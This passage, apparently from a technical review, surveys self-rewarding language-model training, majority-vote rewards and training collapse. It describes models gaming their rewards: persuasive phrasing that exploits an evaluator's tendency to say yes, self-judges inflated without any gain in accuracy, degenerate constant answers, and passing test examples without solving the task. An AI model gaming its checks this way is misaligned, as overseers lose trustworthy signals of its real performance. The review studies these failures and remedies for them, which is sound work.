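4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair, unless they tied.
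5. The model trained on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The table shows how often each model ranked two answers the same way people did, and how often its own answers beat those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) |
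|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1% | – | – |
| Human-written answers and grading examples | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| One round of self-grading | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| Two rounds of self-grading | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

Most of the improvement in grading came before the model graded anything for itself. Training on examples filtered by human rankings added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-grading added 3.0.

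The wins are harder to interpret because another AI model, GPT-4, judged them. AI judges tend to favour long answers, and the answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later models. However, the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

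Outside information also entered in other ways. When the researchers left out the grading examples, the model gave almost everything a 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. They also needed human rankings to choose between two grading prompts. The same model's grades matched those rankings 65.1% of the time with one prompt and only 26.6% with the other. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to help decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues find in their survey that many later methods also keep some human input, such as a supervised starting model, human-written prompts or a human-designed judging format.

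### Grading the grades

Yuan and colleagues' self-grading rounds trained the model to answer, but not to grade. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model judges its own gradings. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, first trained on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. It then wrote seven answers to each request and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, it compared its gradings in pairs and chose the one it judged more accurate in each pair. The best and worst gradings became a preference pair for training the model to grade.

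To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers treated answers with similar marks as equally good. They preferred the shortest answer near the top of each request's range of marks and rejected the longest near the bottom. For example, if the marks for a request ran from 2 to 5, in the last round 3.8 and above counted as near the top, and 3.2 and below as near the bottom. Average length stayed at about 2,000 characters.

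With GPT-4 again choosing the winners, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. The same training without a meta-judge raised it to 35.5%.

There is less evidence that the model became a better judge. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% to 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. When the model chose the pairs itself, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but the version without a meta-judge reached 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first and then declined.

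The meta-judge also developed a strong bias towards higher marks. It preferred the grading with the higher mark 63.0% of the time at first, and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. As a result, the judge learned to mark more generously, and its average mark for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. Adding the same amount to every mark would not change which answer wins, so comparing answers cannot reveal this kind of drift. But the scale stops at 5, and as the marks get closer to that limit, the judge becomes less able to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

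### What the theory guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why such training succeeds. In their version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, not a grade the model writes. A penalty discourages large changes in any one round. If the reward and penalty have equal weight and training works perfectly, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

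Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to 1762 as the year De Luc published his thermometer experiments, and 40% to the correct year, 1772. Over three rounds, the probability of the wrong year rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the model had started with 60% on 1772, the same process would have raised the probability of the correct year to 96%.

The theory measures a model's hesitancy by a number κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. This number can be huge for long answers. If the likeliest answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and κ is about 38,000. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail badly when κ is large compared with the number of training examples. For T rounds with n examples each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they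 prove that

P(top answer has probability 1 − δ or less) ≤ 1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the starting model's κ, and c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its top answer across all prompts and rounds. γ is the smallest log-probability gap between the top answer and the runner-up. The proof also assumes that the type of model being trained can represent the ideal result of training.

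The second term in the square brackets reflects the influence of the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With the invented values n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 64, the expression in the brackets equals 18.0 after one round, 12.4 after two and 10.7 after three, and it never falls below 10.

The formula supports a weaker claim than Fu and colleagues' conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Their definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c and the second term cannot exceed the first. Extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A hesitant starting model also makes c small, which weakens the guarantee however many rounds follow.

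The guarantee covers only the model's confidence in its favourite answer. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the model that settled on 1762 would count as a success. The theory also explains little about Yuan and colleagues' results, because their model's written marks drew on human rankings.

### Rewarding the word "Yes"

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a simple reward that could be checked against known answers. A model solves a problem, and an evaluator, which can be the same model, reads the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "Yes".

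When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to solve school maths problems using its own grades, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. Training with the correct answers was hardly any faster. But the model may have learned little new maths. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested the same model without this training on the same problems in a different set-up, and it scored 87%. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the form that Rentschler and Roberts required.

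When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer over and over or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They think the model had learned to exploit the evaluator's acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree regardless of the question. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the same tricks worked on most of the evaluators.

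A small number of known answers prevented the collapse. When the evaluator was given the correct answer to 10% of the training problems before judging the solutions, accuracy stayed stable. With answers to only 1% of the problems, accuracy fell slightly.

### Why 1% was enough

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. How the reward is calculated offers a more specific explanation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for a plain, correct solution and 99% for a wrong one padded with persuasive phrases. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, which is −0.05 for the correct solution and −0.01 for the wrong one, so the wrong solution scores 0.04 higher.

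Now suppose the evaluator can see the correct answer, and the probability of "Yes" for the wrong solution drops to 0.1%. The wrong solution's reward is then −6.9, while a correct solution still gets about zero. If the evaluator sees the answer on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.07, which outweighs the gain of 0.04. If the reward were the probability itself rather than its logarithm, the wrong solution would still gain about 0.04 on most problems but lose only about 0.01 on average from the known answers, so persuasion would still raise the average reward.

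The solver also has no information about which problems the evaluator has answers to, so it can't limit its persuasive phrases to the others. Ticket inspectors who check one passenger in a hundred can deter fare dodgers in the same way if the fine is large enough. The known answers only have to make solving the problem earn more reward than persuading the evaluator, and don't have to teach the model maths.

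The timing probably matters too. The training method compares six solutions to the same problem and favours those with above-average rewards. If all six are wrong, checking them against a known answer lowers all their rewards together, so the model learns little. Here, the model was still solving most problems when the tricks began to appear, so there were correct solutions to favour. Adding 1% of known answers after a collapse might do much less. The result also comes from problems with whole-number answers, where an evaluator can easily see that a solution doesn't match.

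### Making the judge answer first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a hidden answer key to measure how far a model could exploit its own grader. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths problems with its reasoning suppressed, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its answers and trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not become inflated.

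A separate panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, also let through more of the wrong answers, 44% before the training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou used a similar panel to supply the reward, that share rose from 41% to 73%.

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason at length and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. Self-grading is therefore easiest to exploit on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where it has the most to learn.

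The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two cut this to 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer throughout. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here.

When Zhou used a stricter version as the reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented exploitation, but the model's accuracy in maths stayed flat.

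The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. In this experiment, the same model was right 93% of the time as a judge but only about 20% of the time as a writer, because Zhou had suppressed the writer's reasoning. Zhou also had judges pick the best of 16 attempts at programming problems. A judge with 8 billion parameters overrated its choices less when it first wrote its own solution, but a judge with 1.7 billion parameters overrated them slightly more, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy also requires answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out essays.

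### Training a judge to be consistent

Another approach for open-ended tasks is to train the judge to agree with itself. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that read two responses, write a critique and pick the better one. The model judges each pair eight times. The method averages these verdicts, counting −1 for the first response and +1 for the second, then adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the total gives the new label.

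For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the total is +0.25 and the second response wins, despite the current majority. The model earns a reward for verdicts that match the label and for critiques that resemble its other critiques of the same pair.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 73.5% on five tests of judging, compared with 70.9% before training and 72.5% after reinforcement learning on human labels. The share of its training labels that matched human preferences rose from 80% to 91.5%. However, Liang and colleagues had used human labels to remove examples that the model already judged correctly all eight times.

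This method can correct verdicts that vary, but it cannot detect a stable bias. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict in every sample and every round, and would earn the full reward. Training nevertheless made a smaller Qwen model less sensitive to the order of the responses, although the reward did not test for this. To find wrong training labels, Liang and colleagues had to compare them with human preferences. They removed the labels that contradicted those preferences, about 9.5% of the total in the later stages, and retrained the model. Its average score hardly changed, so the wrong labels seem to have done little harm here.

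### Labels based on how an answer was made

Chu and colleagues avoid training the judge on its own verdicts. Their system has a challenger that writes hard tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. The judge trains on pairs of answers that the researchers rank by how the system produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the other, an answer built by solving parts of the task separately ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

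Both rankings are assumptions, so the researchers checked them against an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Its judgments matched the first kind of ranking 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. They matched the second kind only 21% of the time in the first round, because the solver was not yet good enough to solve the parts. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. If Claude's judgments are right, this half of the training data mostly trained the model's own judge toward the wrong preference for the first three rounds.

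The system as a whole still improved through all ten rounds. Its average score on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8. With a judge that did not train, progress stalled after about three rounds and the score ended at 16.4. These results are good evidence that a judge can keep up with an improving model if its labels don't depend on its own scores. However, the judge began as a ready-made model for scoring answers, built using human annotations, and the researchers used test scores to decide which version of the system to keep. They also relied on Claude to learn when assembling an answer from parts had begun to produce better answers, because nothing inside the system showed this.

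## Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer

A model can also produce its own reward without grading anything. When it answers the same question many times, its answers usually differ, and the most common one tends to be right more often than one picked at random. In 2025 researchers turned this into a majority-vote reward, which a model gets for giving the most common answer among its own samples. Persuasive phrasing doesn't affect the reward, because only the final answer counts. But a wrong answer still gets the full reward if it is the most common one.

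### Sixteen answers to one question

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without the answer key. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question many times (64 in the main experiments).
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
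3. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.
5. The updated model votes again when the question next comes up.

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model responds 16 times. Seven responses give 12, four give 10 and the other five are spread across other answers. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, so the seven correct responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the same rewards an answer key would have given. The average reward is 0.44, so each correct response is 0.56 above average and each wrong one is 0.44 below.

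Now suppose that three responses give 10, one gives the correct answer, 12, and the other twelve all give different wrong answers. The label is 10, so the three responses that match it earn 1 and the correct one earns 0. The other twelve also earn 0, as they would have with an answer key, so 12 of the 16 rewards are still right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". On a set of hard competition problems, the first votes of a 7-billion-parameter maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, produced the right label only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right.

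The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the untrained model was right on only about 13% of its attempts at these problems, so a reward of 0 for every response would have been correct about 87% of the time. In the group where the label is 10, training also makes the one correct response less likely, no matter how many of the other rewards are right.

A vote can also go wrong by chance. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote of 15 samples picks the right one about 65% of the time, and a vote of 63 about 79%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how this reliability varies between questions. The vote also discards information, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A label that wins with 3 of 16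 votes counts as much as one that wins with all 16.

Training still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 46.7% to 83.4%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the accuracy of the model's majority answer over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. A single answer from the trained model was therefore more accurate than the untrained model's majority answer, which had supplied the first training labels. On graduate-level science questions, however, the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

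Some of the improvement probably came from better presentation. Before training, a smaller version of the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which would be surprising if mathematics was the main obstacle. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its responses to them were 73% shorter. The untrained model may often have given long responses without stating a final answer in the required form.

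### When every answer is 1

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran similar training for longer and on a larger problem set, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 17,398 competition problems in DAPO. At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. This is training collapse, a fall in accuracy while the self-generated reward stays high or rises. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with a string of incoherent text followed by the number 1.

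Giving the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward. If all 32 responses to every problem end in 1, then 1 is always the majority answer and every response matches it. Solving the problems takes more skill and can at best earn the same reward.

A model can reach this state without losing its ability to do the mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel and earned the full reward both times.

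Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked, which they detected using known answers to 1% of the problems. Another was to record the untrained model's majority answer to each problem and use those answers as labels throughout training. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. The last was to train on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's samples agreed most. Accuracy then held up through three passes over the data.

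### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that collapse follows from how such rewards work. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training maximises the reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability is

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

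Each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move the odds in the same direction, but less far. He and colleagues call this sharpening. The formula contains no term for the correct answer, and neither does the theory of self-rewarding, where the example was a model that grew surer that De Luc had published in 1762.

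The calculation measures each change from the latest model. If the penalty always measured change from the original model, the probability would stop at 64%. He and colleagues varied the strength of such a penalty, along with three other settings, but nearly all of their runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five different rewards, all computed from the model's own outputs. Accuracy rose and then fell with each reward, but the pattern differed between rewards.

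| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how far the model is from treating all next tokens as equally likely) | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of the tokens in the response | Repetition |
| Low average uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

The arithmetic explains the last three. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so at 90% per token, 20 tokens have a probability of about 12% and 50 tokens about 0.5%. Rewarding this probability therefore favors short responses. An average over tokens doesn't have this bias, but a model can raise it by repeating a phrase, since each repetition is easy to predict.

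He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its first answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

In runs of 600 training steps, the model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. The researchers suggest that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few problems without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so none is above average and the problem no longer affects training. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the model still gives different answers, so a habit that produces agreement everywhere keeps earning reward. This would explain why test-time training, which often uses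 a few dozen questions, has been safer than training on a large collection.

He and colleagues then measured how long models took to collapse. They trained seven models with the majority-vote reward and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were right, which ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with true labels, and this test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they count a reward as right only if it matches the one the answer key would give. A developer without a key would therefore have to recognise collapse by some other sign.

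### Adding up the errors in a batch

Sharpening alone can't explain how a model's majority answers improve, as they did on MATH-500. Wilson and colleagues think it is a mistake to explain the improvement one problem at a time. Each response has a gradient, a list of the parameter changes that would make the response more probable. A training step weights each gradient by how far the response's reward is above or below average, then adds up the gradients for the whole batch, which often contains hundreds of problems. In batches of 64 or 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem.

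A wrong label therefore has little influence on the problem it belongs to. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

To see when errors do harm, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority labels with the one from true labels:

majority update = (1 − b) × true update + sideways part

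The number b is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true update that is missing. It mostly acts like a smaller step in the right direction. The sideways part is at right angles to the true update, and its length divided by the length of the true update is the misdirection, R. They prove that

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of problems in the batch and ε is the share with wrong labels. The typical length of a sideways error on one problem is s_e, and that of a true gradient is s_g. The coherence ρ_e is how closely the errors on different problems line up, on average, and ρ_g is the same measure for the true gradients. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

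The table gives R when half the labels are wrong, the two lengths are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on problems with a correct majority.

| Problems in the batch | Errors unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as coherent as the true gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors cancel in a large batch and coherent ones don't, just as averaging removes random error but not systematic error.

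Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates on five models using the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Even two updates from true labels don't align perfectly if they come from different problems, so the first column of figures is a realistic ceiling for the second. The last column estimates the cosine for an unlimited number of problems, and sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.

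| Model | True labels against true labels | Majority labels against true labels | Estimate without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

On average, then, majority labels moved the models in the same direction as true labels, and their errors were no more coherent than those of a random reward.

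These comparisons leave out problems on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update there. Majority votes often produce one, and if every response is wrong, they reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these problems for Qwen3-4B, the estimate barely changed, at 0.985, but the misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

Their clearest experiment started with correct rewards and corrupted some of them, either at random or by a rule. The rule corrupted the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so every error favoured shorter responses. The table gives the estimated cosine similarity between the resulting update and the true update for Qwen3-1.7B.

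| Rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If 30% of rewards are flipped at random, a correct response gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update is 40% as long but points in the same direction. When the rule flips 30% of rewards, the update points slightly away from the truth. The error rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether self-made labels are safe to train on.

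Although each step matched in direction, training with majority labels improved the model less than training with true ones. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's majority answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch for majority-label training did not close the gap, so errors within single steps can't be the whole cause.

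### Whether the two accounts conflict

Wilson and colleagues say that training can correct wrong majorities, while He and colleagues say that it amplifies what a model already prefers. Both effects appear in both sets of results. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which it mostly rewarded wrong answers, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems it had first got wrong, and wrong on three of the 68 it had first got right.

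Training on majority labels improved single answers about 90% as much as training on true labels did, but it improved majority answers only about a quarter as much. This gap is another sign of sharpening, because most of what the model learned was to give its existing majority answer more reliably.

The two studies also cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues analysed up to 20 steps, while collapse in He and colleagues' most stable runs took about 1,000. A model moving towards answering 1 everywhere is rewarded for the same wrong answer on problem after problem, so its errors have become coherent. There was a hint of this early in training, when errors from different steps lined up slightly over nine steps (0.030, against 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true gradients) and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. No one has followed the errors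 from this stage through to collapse.

One prediction by Wilson and colleagues seems to conflict with the evidence. They expect trouble when a model revisits the same problems until its errors accumulate. He and colleagues' model trained on the same 32 problems for 600 steps without collapsing, and in another run it improved on outside tests even though almost all of its 32 majority answers were wrong. Errors probably stop accumulating once the model's responses agree, because training on those problems then no longer changes the model, even though its answers to them are still wrong.

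The studies also differ on stored labels. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model delivered only 63% of the true update at step 20, compared with 98% for fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that stored labels trained a model about as well as fresh ones and more stably. Both findings can be true, because stored labels provide a weaker signal but don't change if the model develops a bad habit during training.

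### Rewards tied to confidence

Other methods reward a model for being sure of its answer. This ties the reward directly to the model's own state. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies the confirmation bias that results, using three measures:

- **Noise:** how far the self-generated rewards are from the true ones.
- **Coupling:** how closely the rewards follow the model's own predictions.
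- **Skew:** whether the model over-rewards wrong answers more than it under-rewards right ones.

Suppose a model gives the wrong reward to 10 of 100 answers. If it over-rewards five wrong answers and under-rewards five right ones, the errors are balanced. If it over-rewards ten wrong answers, the noise is the same but the skew is much worse. If those ten are also the answers it was surest of, the coupling is strong, and the model will probably over-reward them again in the next round.

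Wilson and colleagues' comparison supports the concern about coupling. On Qwen3-1.7B, the update from a self-certainty reward had an estimated cosine of 0.90 with the true update, or 0.97 after they controlled for response length, compared with 1.00 for majority voting. On the two Llama models, the cosines for self-certainty were 0.76 and 0.79 with length controlled. A general preference for confident answers pushes the updates from every problem in a similar direction, so a larger batch won't cancel its effect.

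*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* reduces reliance on any one model's confidence by computing rewards from several models and using their disagreements to choose what to train on. This approach beat the best confidence-based method by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with true answers. But it can't remove mistakes that all the models make, and language models have many mistakes in common.

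### Paying for rare answers

Another way to resist collapse is to pay a bonus for unusual answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how large the bonus has to be. Take a group of 16 in which 15 responses agree and one differs. Suppose the bonus is c × log(1/share), where share is the fraction of the group that gave the answer. The lone response earns 2.77c, and each of the others earns 1 + 0.06c. The rare answer comes out ahead only if c is greater than about 0.37. For a group of G responses the threshold is

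c > 1 / log(G − 1)

which is about 0.24 for a group of 64.

Where the bonus enters the calculation also matters. Many training methods divide each response's score by the spread of rewards in its group. When nearly all responses agree, the spread is small, so the division magnifies the majority's advantage. It also magnifies a bonus added beforehand, but not one added afterwards, which therefore has to be about two to three times larger.

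A weaker correction can prevent collapse if it is applied early, before one answer dominates. Hwang and Hwang analysed a simpler case in which the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees, and a second term of strength c pushes the model towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers, the model always settles on one if c is below 0.1, and always stays spread out if c is above about 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If one answer starts at 20% and the others split the rest equally, a c of 0.18 is enough to prevent collapse. If it starts at 40%, c has to be 0.27.

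In a test on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse. The model became more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, but its single answers were less accurate than with plain majority voting. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by probability. It can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority, so the user needs some other way to recognise the right answer to benefit from it.

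*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software tools to check the model's answers. Without this check, a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. The tools can correct the majority answer used as the label before the model is rewarded for matching it.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

Some systems also have a model write the problems. He et al. describe several, including R-Zero, in which one model writes problems and another learns to solve them using its own majority votes. The problem-writing model gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, which is meant to keep the problems at a useful level of difficulty.

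But a solver can also split its votes because a problem is ambiguous or has no answer, so the writer could earn rewards for bad problems. Filtering out those problems improves only the questions. Even on a clear, solvable problem, the solver's most common answer can be wrong, and the solver will train on it.

Absolute Zero, another of these systems, checks the answers instead. It writes programming tasks and runs the code to see whether a solution works. A similar check works for some mathematics. Finding a formula for an integral can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed formula by comparing numerical values at several points.

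He and colleagues tried self-checking on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. As with sudoku, an answer is much easier to check than to find. Models that judged whether their own expressions reached the target did much better than models rewarded for confidence. The accuracy of the rewards fell at first, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered while the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

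He et al. expect checks by compilers and proof checkers to remain reliable as models improve, because these programs don't depend on the model. This holds only for what the programs test. Running code on a set of examples won't reveal errors on other inputs, and a model trained on the results can learn to pass the examples without solving the task.
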